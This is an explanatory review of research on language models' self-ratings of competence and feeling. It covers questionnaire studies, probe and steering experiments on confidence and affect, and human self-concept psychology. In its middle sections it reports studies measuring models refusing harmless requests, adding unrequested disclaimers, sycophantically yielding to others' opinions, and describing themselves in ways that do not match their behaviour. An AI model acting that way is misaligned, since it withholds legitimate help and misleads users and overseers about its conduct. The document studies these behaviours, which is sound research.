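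The affective questions did not form a single group either. In both Gemini and Claude, intrinsic value grouped with study strategies and self-regulation, well away from test anxiety. Claude also had two small extra factors, one for finding the subject interesting and one for finding it important. This doesn't contradict the affective factor of pleasantness, goals and self-esteem, because a survey with other affective questions might group them differently. But it casts doubt on whether everything affective forms one factor in models' self-ratings.

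Claude's answers for imaginary students, who never took a test, contained a self-efficacy factor and an anxiety factor. A model can evidently produce both factors from what it learned about people in training, with no information about its own work. This doesn't prove that the two factors in its self-ratings on tasks arise the same way, but their presence can't rule it out.

### Reliable answers that don't match behaviour

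The poor results might have come from using questionnaires written for people, so Contreras wrote 240 statements and 60 scenarios about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each one to every model 30 times.

Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, most of them small. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the five-factor solution because it was the most stable and the easiest to interpret. The broadest factor, responsiveness, is a "good assistant" factor, with statements from 11 of the 12 topics he had planned. None of the five is a feeling factor, but this is weak evidence against one, because he deliberately wrote "I tend to" instead of "I feel" and avoided words such as "enjoy".

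Contreras then compared the models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. Each model replied to 20 everyday requests, five times each. Human raters judged a sample of 300 replies on the same five characteristics, and three language models judged all 2,500.

| Factor | A high score means that the model | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with those of the judging models |
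|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | .97 | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | stays in scope and withholds judgement | .97 | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | refuses ambiguous requests | .94 | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | .93 | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | .94 | .40 | .53 |

Cronbach's alpha is a common measure of internal reliability, or how well the questions in a scale agree with each other. If all the questions vary equally, it is

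alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of questions and r is their average correlation. The responsiveness scale has 29 questions, so an alpha of .97 requires an average correlation of only about .55. Values above .90 usually count as excellent.

Despite these alpha values, the average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the other models described themselves, but the human raters placed it slightly above average in guardedness. Alpha, like factor analysis, is calculated only from the answers, so a model that always describes itself as cautious will get consistent scores for guardedness however it behaves.

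Noise in the human ratings limits how strongly they can correlate with the models' self-ratings. The ratings of guardedness were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about .75, but the actual correlation was −.14. Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of .40 when its noisier human ratings would have limited even a perfect self-report to about .56. With only 25 models, however, the confidence interval for verbosity includes zero. The 20 requests may also have given the models too few chances to show some of these characteristics.

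Self-reports of responsiveness correlated .53 with language models' ratings and .18 with people's, so replacing the human raters with models would have made the self-reports look more accurate. The evidence for a real difference between the correlations is modest (p = .04, without correction for multiple tests). Length and formatting did not explain the difference. It may arise because models share an idea of what a good assistant is like and use it both to describe themselves and to judge each other.

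### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Predicting single actions from a model's general description of itself is a severe test, because people's broad personality scores also predict single actions poorly. Specific intentions predict them better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the two approaches in eleven models. One questionnaire measured the usual broad personality traits. The other asked about an exact behaviour, such as turning over cards carefully in a particular game. It followed the theory of planned behaviour, which explains an action by a person's intention, attitude to the action, social pressure and sense of control.

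For each model, the researchers correlated self-reports with behaviour across 54 conditions that differed in settings and instructions, so the data points in each correlation are repeated runs of one model. Half of the tests had the questionnaire and the task in one conversation, and the other half had them in separate conversations. In both setups, the prompts included no instruction to be consistent.

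| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty: stating and updating confidence in an answer | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy: giving in to others' opinion | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias: making stereotyped associations | −.59 | −.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation was .40 without the bias task, about as high as in studies of people, and .25 with it. Only three of the 88 correlations involving personality traits were statistically significant, fewer than expected by chance.

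The negative figures for implicit bias mean that a model made more stereotyped associations when it expressed a stronger intention to avoid them. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this from research on people who try to suppress a bias. The self-report predicts the behaviour, but in the opposite direction to the stated intention.

The sycophancy results show how putting a questionnaire and a behavioural test in the same conversation can create agreement between them. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar whether the two parts shared a conversation or not (correlation .59), but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−.02), so the questionnaire apparently changed what the models did next. Separating the two parts lowered Qwen 235B's overall correlation between self-report and behaviour from .72 to −.14, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3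 70B still had a clearly positive correlation. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not restore the link to behaviour.

These findings are compatible with Contreras's, because he asked about general habits, used separate conversations and compared models with each other, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues asked about specific actions and compared each model with itself. A model's score on a general questionnaire is therefore unlikely to show how cautious or capable it is, but its answer to a question about a particular task may still be informative.

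The seven-question form is closer to the second kind because it asks about a single task. Its ratings come after the answer and can't change it, so the effect seen with sycophancy can't explain why competence ratings predict errors. The honesty result is also encouraging because it concerns confidence and mostly remained after the separation. Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional, though, because they couldn't run one of their checks on it.

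None of the four tasks tests a model's reports of feeling. A comparable test of pleasantness ratings would let a model choose between tasks in a new conversation and check whether it picks the ones it had rated as pleasant.

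## What happens inside a model when it rates itself

A model could give separate competence and affective ratings because it computes two different quantities while it works. It could also have one overall estimate of how the task went and express it differently depending on the question. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from ratings alone, but they might be able to by examining the model's internal calculations. Most researchers who have looked inside models studied either confidence or affect, not both, so the evidence on each is better than the evidence on how they relate.

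### Probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in each of its layers, of which there are usually dozens. A probe is a direction in these activations that researchers find from examples and use to read off a concept. To make a probe for happiness, they can record the activations while the model writes happy replies and again while it writes sad ones, and subtract the averages:

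v = average activations in happy replies − average activations in sad replies

The probe scores a new token by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in v and adding the results. Suppose each token has only two activations, which average (3, 1) in happy replies and (1, 1) in sad ones. Then v is (2, 0). The happy average scores 6, the sad average scores 2, and a new token with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the happy average's score.

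A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers also try steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs. If a rating rises when they add v and falls when they subtract it, the direction affects the rating. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could read a model's confidence from its activations at several places in the text where steering had no effect on the rating.

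### Where a confidence rating comes from

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when someone asks, or forms an estimate while answering and retrieves it later. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

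Steering the model's activations at the line break after its answer raised or lowered its confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. Steering there should therefore have no effect if the model works out its confidence only on request. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but in later layers (30 to 35), while steering at the token just after the line break did not. This suggests that the model forms an estimate right after the answer and moves it to the colon when it produces a rating.

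In another experiment, the researchers copied the line break's activations from a question with a low confidence rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. Copying activations from another high-confidence question did not lower the rating, so the activations there seem to hold information about confidence and not only about the particular answer.

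Kumaran and colleagues also prevented the model from using certain earlier tokens when it wrote the rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the line break changed about 21 percent. This worked only with a short prompt, probably because longer instructions gave the information other routes to the colon. Most of the effects in the study were partial, and the researchers think other processes may contribute.

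The stored estimate contains information beyond how probable the answer's words were. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10 percent of the variance in confidence ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38 percent. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that the activations encode a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

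On the seven-question form, the rating questions come before the answer, so a model could prepare its ratings as it works. The DeepMind result suggests that a model would form some estimate of confidence even without the form. The researchers did not ask about effort, understanding or ability, so the result does not show whether a model would also estimate those.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

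A later paper gives a different account of the extra information. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models then saw their answers again and decided whether to show them to a user or say "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, he calculated

gap = AUROC for the decision to commit − AUROC for being correct

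A measure that reflects only the chance of being right should predict both about equally well, so the gap should be near zero. Across four models and two sets of questions, the median gap was .13 for confidence stated in words and .02 for confidence based on the probabilities of the answer options. Stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs of .53 to .65.

The gap alone proves little, because if a model withheld every answer below some confidence cut-off, its confidence would predict the decision perfectly however badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness.

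In two Gemma models, the activations after the answer predicted whether the model would later commit to it or withhold it, before any mention of withholding answers. The directions for committing and for being correct were roughly at right angles, so activations can shift along one without shifting along the other. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed the decision. Similarly, in an earlier experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering probability-based confidence upwards made Gemma 3 withhold fewer answers.

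The 38 percent figure therefore shows that stated confidence reflects more than the answer's probability, but the rest may be readiness to commit to the answer rather than a better judgement of it. Ability and confidence ratings might rise together in the competence factor because both reflect this readiness. That would explain why the factor is clean even though its ratings predict errors only modestly within a task. This is a guess, since Kumaran did not collect ability ratings.

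### Information that doesn't reach the rating

In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to name words from their definitions, looking for something like the human experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". But it could pick the right word from four options, and it produced the word in all 20 attempts when given the first letter.

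Before each attempt to name a word, the models rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could pick it from four options, a judgment psychologists call a feeling of knowing. The ratings were no better than chance at predicting whether a model would name the word, and a version of the question designed to spread the ratings out reached AUROCs of only .50 to .59. Signals that the researchers computed from the models, including a probe and the variety among twenty sampled answers, did better, at .52 to .84.

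The mismatch between ratings and test results may partly reflect a difference in task, since the rating was about recognizing the word and the test was about naming it. The models recognized most of the words they could not name, so a high rating before a failure was often accurate. But this difference can't fully explain the mismatch. When Xia and colleagues put the same question in yes-or-no form, the probability of "Yes" predicted failures better than chance. The model's probabilities therefore contained some information about the coming failure that its written rating did not include.

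The probes may mainly detect how hard a word is, rather than anything the model knows about itself. The other five models' failure rate on a word was a better predictor of a model's failures than any probe of that model's own activations. The same ambiguity is the main problem in interpreting competence ratings.

### Asking a model how happy it is

The most detailed study of affective ratings is Martorell and Bianchi's *Don't Ask* (2026). They tested eight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. Sixty topics were everyday ones, such as baking bread. The other forty, such as a rejected job application, were meant to bring out a particular state.

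The researchers built probes for wellbeing (sad or happy), interest (bored or interested), focus (distracted or focused) and impulsivity (planning or impulsive). They told each model to adopt one state or its opposite while answering neutral questions, then compared the activations. The probes passed two checks. In the first, the researchers used the probes to steer the models, and another model comparing pairs of replies picked the one meant to show more of the intended state 63 to 97 percent of the time. In the second, they instructed a model to reply in, for example, the happiest way possible, then deleted the instruction. The probe scored that reply higher than one written under the opposite instruction.

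After every turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, such as "how happy you are right now". They then removed the question and answer before continuing the conversation. They read each probe before the question, averaged over the model's latest reply, and again after the question, just before the model wrote its rating. For comparison, they also read the probe at the start of the model's next ordinary reply.

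| Concept | Link between rating and probe before the question | Link between rating and probe after the question | Shift in the probe after the question | Shift after a question about length | Change in rating from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | .11 | .33 | −2.81 | −2.85 | 2.1 points |
| Interest | .02 | .27 | −5.27 | −5.23 | 0.9 points |
| Focus | .03 | .09 | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.9 points |
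| Impulsivity | .03 | .09 | 2.96 | 2.74 | 1.0 points |

These figures are averages over the eight models. Each link is the number of standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one standard deviation, after removing gradual trends over the conversation. Each shift is the difference, in standard deviations, between the probe score after the question and the probe score at the start of the next ordinary reply.

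The ratings bore little relation to probe scores measured before the question. Over a conversation, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell. Even where the relationship was positive and statistically significant, scores measured before the question explained only 2 percent of the variance in the ratings, compared with 13.6 percent for scores measured after it.

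Asking the affective question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Probe scores at the start of one ordinary reply correlated .50 with those at the start of the next, but the correlation fell to .12 when the affective question came in between. The rating is therefore a poor measure of the model's state before the question.

A question about the length of the last reply shifted the probes as much as a question about happiness did, so the cause is probably the format, and the shift doesn't show that asking about happiness makes a model unhappy. All the questions required a single-digit answer. The interest probe was built using a "bored" instruction to keep replies minimal, so a one-digit answer may register as boredom on that probe. This would fit with interest having shifted most, although Martorell and Bianchi don't test it.

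Steering shows that the affective directions influence the ratings. It moved the rating the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, and the opposite way in two. In the two smallest LLaMA models, the researchers tried 20 random directions for each concept, and the probe's direction outperformed all of them in only half the cases.

In LLaMA 3B, steering only the text before the question barely changed the ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity, but steering from the question onwards had nearly the full effect. Focus was a partial exception, since steering the earlier text produced 29 percent of the effect.

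### Ratings that agree more than the states do

The correlations among the four concepts matter most for factor analysis. The model's ratings of them correlated .23 on average, although it gave each rating in a separate copy of the conversation. The probe scores from before the question correlated −.10, so some of what the ratings share must arise when the model answers.

The pairs show how misleading this could be.

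| Pair | Correlation between ratings | Correlation between probes before the question |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing and interest | .34 | .52 |
| Wellbeing and focus | .42 | −.05 |
| Interest and focus | .44 | −.02 |

A single factor would perfectly fit the correlations among the three ratings, with loadings of .57 for wellbeing, .60 for interest and .74 for focus. Focus would therefore look like the best measure of the factor, yet its probe is unrelated to the wellbeing and interest probes. Noise in the probes could weaken their correlations, but it can't easily explain this pattern, because the wellbeing and interest probes correlate more strongly with each other than the corresponding ratings do.

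The ratings were also not specific to the concept in the question. A rating was most strongly linked to the probe for the same concept in only 9 of the 32 combinations, about as many as expected by chance. In LLaMA 8B, for instance, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe (.77) much more closely than the wellbeing probe (.10).

The models' self-ratings were also not very specific to the model. Martorell and Bianchi asked the models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed, and to rate the assistant in the third person on the same traits. A model's self-ratings correlated at .31 to .44 with its ratings of the assistant and at .27 to .38 with its ratings of the user. For focus, the correlation with the user ratings was stronger than the correlation with the assistant ratings. When a model rates itself, it may partly be rating the mood of the conversation.

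Larger models' ratings of different concepts were more distinct. Each doubling in model size lowered the average correlation between ratings by .18 in the LLaMA family and .07 in Gemma, and larger models' ratings of themselves differed more from their ratings of the user. But each rating did not track the probe for its own concept more specifically, and the link between ratings and the model's internal state before the question did not improve. The link with the state after the question grew stronger with size in LLaMA, though not steadily, and did not change in Gemma. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' finding that larger models separate competence from affect therefore does not by itself show that larger models are better at reporting different internal states.

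These findings come from models of at most 27 billion parameters, which the researchers compressed to save memory. They used one wording per concept and didn't let the models reason before answering. The probes may measure the tone of a reply more than any state behind it. Probes applied after the question might detect the rating that the model is about to write.

### Is affect really different from confidence?

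The two lines of research suggest that a model stores its confidence before anyone asks and makes up its affective rating on the spot, a contrast that Martorell and Bianchi also draw. However, the researchers found their directions in different ways. Kumaran and colleagues compared questions that received high and low confidence ratings, so their direction was bound to be related to the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi used models that were acting happy or sad, and the direction for a happy tone need not be the one that a happiness rating depends on.

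A third study, *AI Wellbeing* (2026), used models' own choices to find affective information present before the question. It reports several measures of whether experiences are good or bad for a model, and these measures agree more with one another in larger models. For one measure, a model reads two conversations presented as its own and chooses the one that made it happier. According to Williams's philosophical review of such research, *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the researchers trained probes to predict these choices from activations that came before the model had to choose. The probes were right 82.9 percent of the time, almost as often as a statistical model fitted to the choices themselves (84.6 percent).

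This means that affective answers can depend on something already present in the activations. It doesn't contradict Martorell and Bianchi, because a conversation's topic may be enough to predict the choice. To compare the two kinds of rating fairly, researchers would have to train a probe on happiness ratings, as Kumaran and colleagues did for confidence.

### Do success and positive affect share a direction?

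If a single direction represented both doing well and feeling good, confidence and pleasantness ratings should rise together. The best evidence for such a direction comes from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026). They trained models to move through a maze described in text, rewarding them for reaching one emoji and penalizing them for reaching another. They chose emoji with no pleasant or unpleasant associations, then compared the models' activations on rewarded and punished paths.

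The directions for reward and punishment were almost opposite, so they form a single axis. The axis also distinguished right from wrong answers on maths and general knowledge questions unrelated to the maze, even among answers with similar confidence. Steering towards punishment made the model's words more negative, lowered its stated confidence and led it to give negative reports about itself. Steering had these effects even in models that had not been trained on the maze, which suggests that the training used an axis that already existed.

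One direction can thus change both a competence rating and affective reports. The main model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, the self-ratings of both Qwen 3 models of that size had a single factor, as we would expect if both kinds of rating depended on a shared direction. The match may be a coincidence, and nobody appears to have looked for this direction in a model with two clear factors while collecting the same ratings.

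The success axis also overlaps little with emotion. Williams reports that it had a cosine of .12 with a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotion concepts, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a cosine closer to 0, but .12 is low enough that success and pleasantness can still vary largely separately.

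The emotion direction comes from an Anthropic study, which Williams also reviews. The researchers recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it read stories about 171 emotions. The main dimension along which the emotions differed correlated at .81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. As Williams describes it, the study doesn't compare this dimension with the model's own successes and failures. It found that the model used much the same directions for its own emotions as for those of a user or a character in a story. This may help explain why Martorell and Bianchi's models rated themselves and the user so similarly.

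Williams argues that none of these directions has been shown to work like pleasure or displeasure. They might represent a preference, a judgement that something is good, or a belief that a goal has been met. An actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. The welfare axis in particular could be an estimate that the task is going well, which would raise both confidence and the chance of a cheerful answer. If so, affective ratings would partly be ratings of competence.

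### Effort, ability and pleasantness in one model

None of these studies tested for effort, ability and pleasantness in the same model. The maze experiments come closest, but they measured general mood and confidence. Martorell and Bianchi's four concepts include no competence rating. So no one has tested whether the two factors in models' self-ratings correspond to two internal signals.

The test would be feasible because several of the models in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study are open. The two versions of Qwen 3 30B would be good to compare, since only the instruct version's ratings had two factors. Researchers could let each model finish a task, record its activations, and ask for each rating in a separate copy of the conversation. They could then use some of the tasks to find a direction in the activations for each rating, and steer the model along that direction on the other tasks.

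If the instruct model's two factors are separate internally, steering it towards high ability should raise confidence and lower reported effort while leaving pleasantness and self-esteem mostly unchanged. The same steering should change all seven ratings in the reasoning version. If it changed all seven in both versions, the two factors would more likely come from how the instruct model turns a common signal into answers.

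## Competence and feeling in people's general views of themselves

Psychologists have long asked people how able they are and how they feel, mostly with questionnaires about school subjects or the person as a whole. Responses to statements such as "I am good at math" and "I like math" form separate factors, but these factors correlate so highly that some methods would detect only one. Self-esteem doesn't fit clearly under either competence or feeling.

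### Being good at a subject and liking it

Academic self-concept is a student's view of themselves at school or in a particular subject. Much of the research on it uses the Self-Description Questionnaire, whose subject scales originally combined statements about ability, such as "I learn things quickly in mathematics", with statements about liking, such as "I look forward to mathematics". Researchers later separated the two kinds.

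Arens and Hasselhorn (2015), in *Differentiation of competence and affect self-perceptions in elementary school students*, gave a short German version to 156 third graders with an average age of nine. It had three statements about being good at maths, three about liking it, and the same six about German. The children answered every statement on the same five-point scale from false to true, so different response scales can't explain the split between ability and liking, though they might explain the split on the seven-question form for language models.

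The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis. Unlike in EFA, the researcher specifies in advance which statements belong to which factor, usually sets all other loadings to zero, and checks how well the model reproduces the data. One measure of fit is

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

where χ² (chi-squared) is the total misfit, N is the number of respondents, and df is how many correlations and variances there are to reproduce minus how many numbers the model estimates. Values near .05 or lower indicate a close fit and values above .10 a poor one. Another measure, the CFI, compares the model with one in which all the statements are unrelated. It is at most 1, and values above .95 are good.

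A model with a single factor for each subject fitted poorly, but one with separate ability and liking factors in each subject fitted very well (RMSEA = .027, CFI = .995). Ability and liking correlated .76 in maths and .77 in German, so they shared almost 60 percent of their variance. Correlations between the maths factors and the German factors were only −.04 to .15.

An exploratory analysis would probably not have separated ability from liking. The published average loadings (.81 for ability and .88 for liking) and the correlation of .76 imply a second eigenvalue of about .8 for the six maths statements, so parallel analysis would keep one factor. With all twelve statements it would keep two, one for maths and one for German. The evidence that children distinguish ability from liking therefore depends on a method that tests for this distinction directly.

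Arens, Yeung and colleagues (2011), in *The Twofold Multidimensionality of Academic Self-Concept*, found that the distinction held in a much larger sample of 1,958 German students in grades 3 to 6. Models with separate competence and affect factors fitted better for maths, German and school in general, and still did when the researchers divided the students by age or gender. Arens and Hasselhorn cite similar results from Australia and French-speaking Canada.

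Arens and Morin (2016), in *Examination of the structure and grade-related differentiation of multidimensional self-concept instruments*, reanalysed what appears to be the same German sample with a method that lets every statement load on every factor. Setting a small but real loading to zero usually raises the estimated correlation between factors, because the model has to account for the loading in some other way. Allowing these extra loadings lowered the average correlation among the questionnaire's eleven factors from .40 to .26. The correlation of .76 in the smaller study may therefore be somewhat too high.

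In their analysis, the maths and German factors were clear, but statements about competence at school in general had loadings of only .05 to .35 on their own factor. They loaded about as strongly on the factors for liking school and for competence in maths and German. Students seem to have a clearer view of their ability in a subject than of their ability at school overall.

Students' self-ratings in different subjects may correlate weakly because students make two kinds of comparison. They compare themselves with their classmates, which should make a strong student feel good at everything, and compare their own subjects with each other, which makes their weaker subject look worse. Arens and Morin say these effects roughly cancel out. A competence rating on such a questionnaire therefore depends partly on how students see their classmates and their other subjects.

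### Change with age

The evidence is mixed on whether younger children confuse being good at something with liking it and come to separate the two as they grow up.

The largest study found that competence and liking did not separate further with age. *Separation of Competency and Affect Components of Multiple Dimensions of Academic Self-Concept* (Marsh, Craven and Debus, 1999) analysed two sets of data, with 11,029 and 1,397 respondents, for ages 7 to 13. As the students got older, their views of reading, maths and school in general became less correlated with each other, but the correlation between competence and liking within each subject stayed high. The researchers recommended separating competence and liking only tentatively, until there was more evidence that they relate differently to other things.

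Arens and Morin found no increase in differentiation from grade 3 to grade 6. Requiring the factor correlations to be equal in all four grades barely affected the fit.

Arens, Marsh and colleagues (2016), in *Math self-concept in preschool children*, followed 420 German preschoolers and could already separate competence from affect in maths. But they also cite one study in which children's views of their reading ability and their attitudes to reading became less correlated between grades 1 and 3, and another, covering grades 1 to 4, in which competence beliefs and motivation were less closely linked in the older children.

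These results would be compatible if most of the change happened in the first years of school, but none of these studies followed the same children from preschool to age 13. The correlation can also fall for reasons other than children distinguishing competence from feeling more clearly. Arens and Morin point out that younger children may mix up statements about ability and liking, so that an ability statement partly measures liking. An analysis that assumes each statement loads on only one factor will then exaggerate the correlation between the factors in younger children.

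Careless answers have the opposite effect. If two scales are averages of noisy answers,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

With a true correlation of .76, reliabilities of .6 would give an observed correlation of .46, and reliabilities of .9 would give .68. As children learn to answer more precisely, the observed correlation would rise even if the true correlation stayed the same, and this rise could hide a real separation.

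### Achievement and effort

In *The Twofold Multidimensionality of Academic Self-Concept*, competence correlated more strongly with achievement than liking did. The same was true of the preschoolers, and only the competence part of their self-concept was related to their earlier achievement in maths.

The order is reversed for effort. Arens and Hasselhorn asked their third graders whether they tried their best at school, tried to solve even very hard tasks, and looked forward to unfamiliar ones. These questions concern how much effort a child is willing to invest rather than how much a task demands.

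| Subject | Correlation of effort with competence | Correlation of effort with liking |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | .32 | .41 |
| German | .40 | .59 |

In maths, liking the subject can account for the whole link between feeling competent and making an effort. Children who feel competent tend to like maths (a correlation of .76), and children who like maths tend to make an effort (.41). If feeling competent were linked to effort only through liking, the two would correlate at .76 × .41 = .31, which is almost exactly the observed value.

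The study is small, however, and when the researchers used both maths factors to predict effort, neither was a statistically significant predictor. The effort scale also wasn't very reliable (alpha .60). Its question about looking forward to unfamiliar tasks is arguably about liking, which would strengthen the link between liking and effort. The result does agree with *Enjoying mathematics or feeling competent in mathematics?* (Pinxten, Marsh and colleagues, 2014). Arens and Hasselhorn report that this study found effort in maths was more closely related to enjoyment, while achievement was more closely related to feeling competent.

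### Each side has parts of its own

Liking is only one of the things psychologists group under affect or value. In Jacquelynne Eccles and Allan Wigfield's expectancy-value model, motivation depends on whether students expect to succeed and how much they value a task. Arens and Hasselhorn list four kinds of value.

| Kind of value | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Enjoyment and interest |
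| Attainment | How important the task is to the person |
| Utility | How useful the task is |
| Cost | The negative consequences of doing it, and what one has to give up |

The four components of task value are distinct in theory but highly correlated in practice, and some researchers have combined enjoyment, importance and usefulness into one scale. This gives some reason to expect ratings of pleasantness and of help towards one's goals to correlate. A task's effect on self-esteem is not one of the four components.

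Psychologists also divide the competence side of self-views into ability self-concept, a general judgement of how good one is in a field, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can do particular tasks. Peiffer, Ellwart and Preckel (2020), in *Ability self-concept and self-efficacy in higher education*, measured both in 1,243 German psychology students, leaving out statements about feeling. The two formed separate factors that correlated .57 to .68.

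These two kinds of competence belief were less closely related than ability and liking were among the third graders. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in age, subject and questionnaire. Still, a factor correlation of .76 is high even for two beliefs about competence. Earlier studies of ability self-concept and self-efficacy that Peiffer and colleagues review found correlations from .27 to .81, so the correlation depends heavily on who answers and what the questions are.

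### Self-esteem is partly about competence

Self-esteem is a person's overall evaluation of themselves. The psychologists Romin Tafarodi and William Swann divide it into self-liking (a sense of one's own worth) and self-competence (a sense of being capable).

*Distinct constructs with a common core* (Arens and Preckel, 2025) measured self-esteem using four statements from a German version of the Rosenberg scale, a standard self-esteem questionnaire. The statements cover both feeling and competence. "Overall, I'm happy with myself" is clearly about liking oneself, whereas "I can do most things just as well as other people" is about ability.

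The students in their study also rated five statements about generalized self-efficacy, such as "I can usually handle whatever comes my way", and four about neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotions, such as "I worry a lot". If the loadings are in the same order as the published list of statements, the self-esteem statement about ability had a small loading on the self-efficacy factor, .19 in the first round of the survey and .17 in the second. The other three self-esteem statements had loadings on that factor that were near zero or slightly negative. The statement about being happy with oneself had a small negative loading on neuroticism (−.14 and −.13).

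Self-esteem as a whole was about equally close to both sides. With each statement restricted to its own factor, the correlations were as follows.

| Pair | Grade 11 | Grade 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem and self-efficacy | .61 | .61 |
| Self-esteem and neuroticism | −.65 | −.54 |
| Self-efficacy and neuroticism | −.60 | −.66 |

An earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2004), which Arens and Preckel summarize, found that self-esteem was more strongly related than self-efficacy to emotional traits, while self-efficacy was more strongly related to motivation, including effort. It is therefore reasonable to classify self-esteem as affective. But the two correlated at about .80, so a researcher who classified self-esteem as partly competence would also have good evidence.

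### A common core

In 2002, Timothy Judge and colleagues argued that self-esteem, self-efficacy and freedom from negative emotion are correlated because they all express a single positive or negative view of oneself, which they called core self-evaluations. They included a fourth trait, locus of control, the belief that one controls what happens in one's life.

According to Arens and Preckel, Judge and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of .60 among the four traits. In two samples, they then fitted a model in which each trait has its own factor and these factors load on one higher factor. Self-esteem had the highest loading in both samples (.93 and .84). Self-efficacy had loadings of .77 and .75, locus of control .82 and .54, and neuroticism −.63 and −.74.

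Part of this core may come from the questionnaires. Judge and colleagues also had ratings from people who knew the respondents. Respondents' ratings of their own self-esteem were more closely related to their ratings of their own neuroticism than to their acquaintances' ratings of their self-esteem. Judge and colleagues took this as a sign that the traits are not really distinct. The same pattern would also appear if people tended to describe themselves in generally good or generally bad terms, which would be a method factor.

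Arens and Preckel tried to reconcile the two views. They surveyed 1,573 students in grade 11 and 1,210 in grade 13 at academic secondary schools in Germany, and compared four models.

| Model | RMSEA, grade 11 | CFI, grade 11 | RMSEA, grade 13 | CFI, grade 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correlated factors, each statement on one factor | .079 | .951 | .076 | .961 |
| The same, with small loadings on the other factors allowed | .057 | .983 | .053 | .987 |
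| A general factor plus three specific factors | .063 | .974 | .053 | .984 |
| The same, with small loadings on the other specific factors allowed | .042 | .993 | .041 | .994 |

The last model fitted best in both years, but some of that is expected because it is also the most flexible, with 30 more freely estimated numbers than the first. RMSEA partly adjusts for this, because a model that estimates more numbers has a smaller df.

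### How one factor and several can both be right

A model with a general factor and specific factors is called a bifactor model. It treats each answer as a sum,

answer = g × general factor + s × specific factor + remainder

where g and s are loadings and the factors are uncorrelated with each other. Two statements about different traits share only the general factor, so they correlate g². Two statements about the same trait also share a specific factor, so they correlate g² + s².

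The hypothetical ratings used earlier to explain factor analysis had correlations of .6 within each group and .2 between the groups. Two factors that correlate .33 fit these correlations perfectly. A general factor with loadings of .45 plus two specific factors with loadings of .63 fits them equally well, since .45² gives the .2 between groups and .45² + .63² gives the .6 within each group.

| Correlation between groups | Two correlated factors: factor correlation | Bifactor model: general loading | Bifactor model: specific loading | Share of explained variance that is general |
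|---|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | .33 | .45 | .63 | 33% |
| .5 | .83 | .71 | .32 | 83% |

In this simple case, the general share equals the correlation between the factors. The argument over whether people have one self-evaluation or several is therefore largely about how big the general share is. By the same reasoning, about three quarters of what the ability and liking factors explain in the third graders' answers about maths would be general, and a quarter would be specific to ability or liking.

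With real data, the specific factors are worth keeping if they predict something. In grade 11, the general factor correlated .51 with satisfaction with life, much more strongly than any specific factor did. In grade 13, it correlated only .28, while the specific factors for self-esteem and neuroticism correlated .40 and −.40, so a researcher who used only a total score would have missed much of the relationship with life satisfaction.

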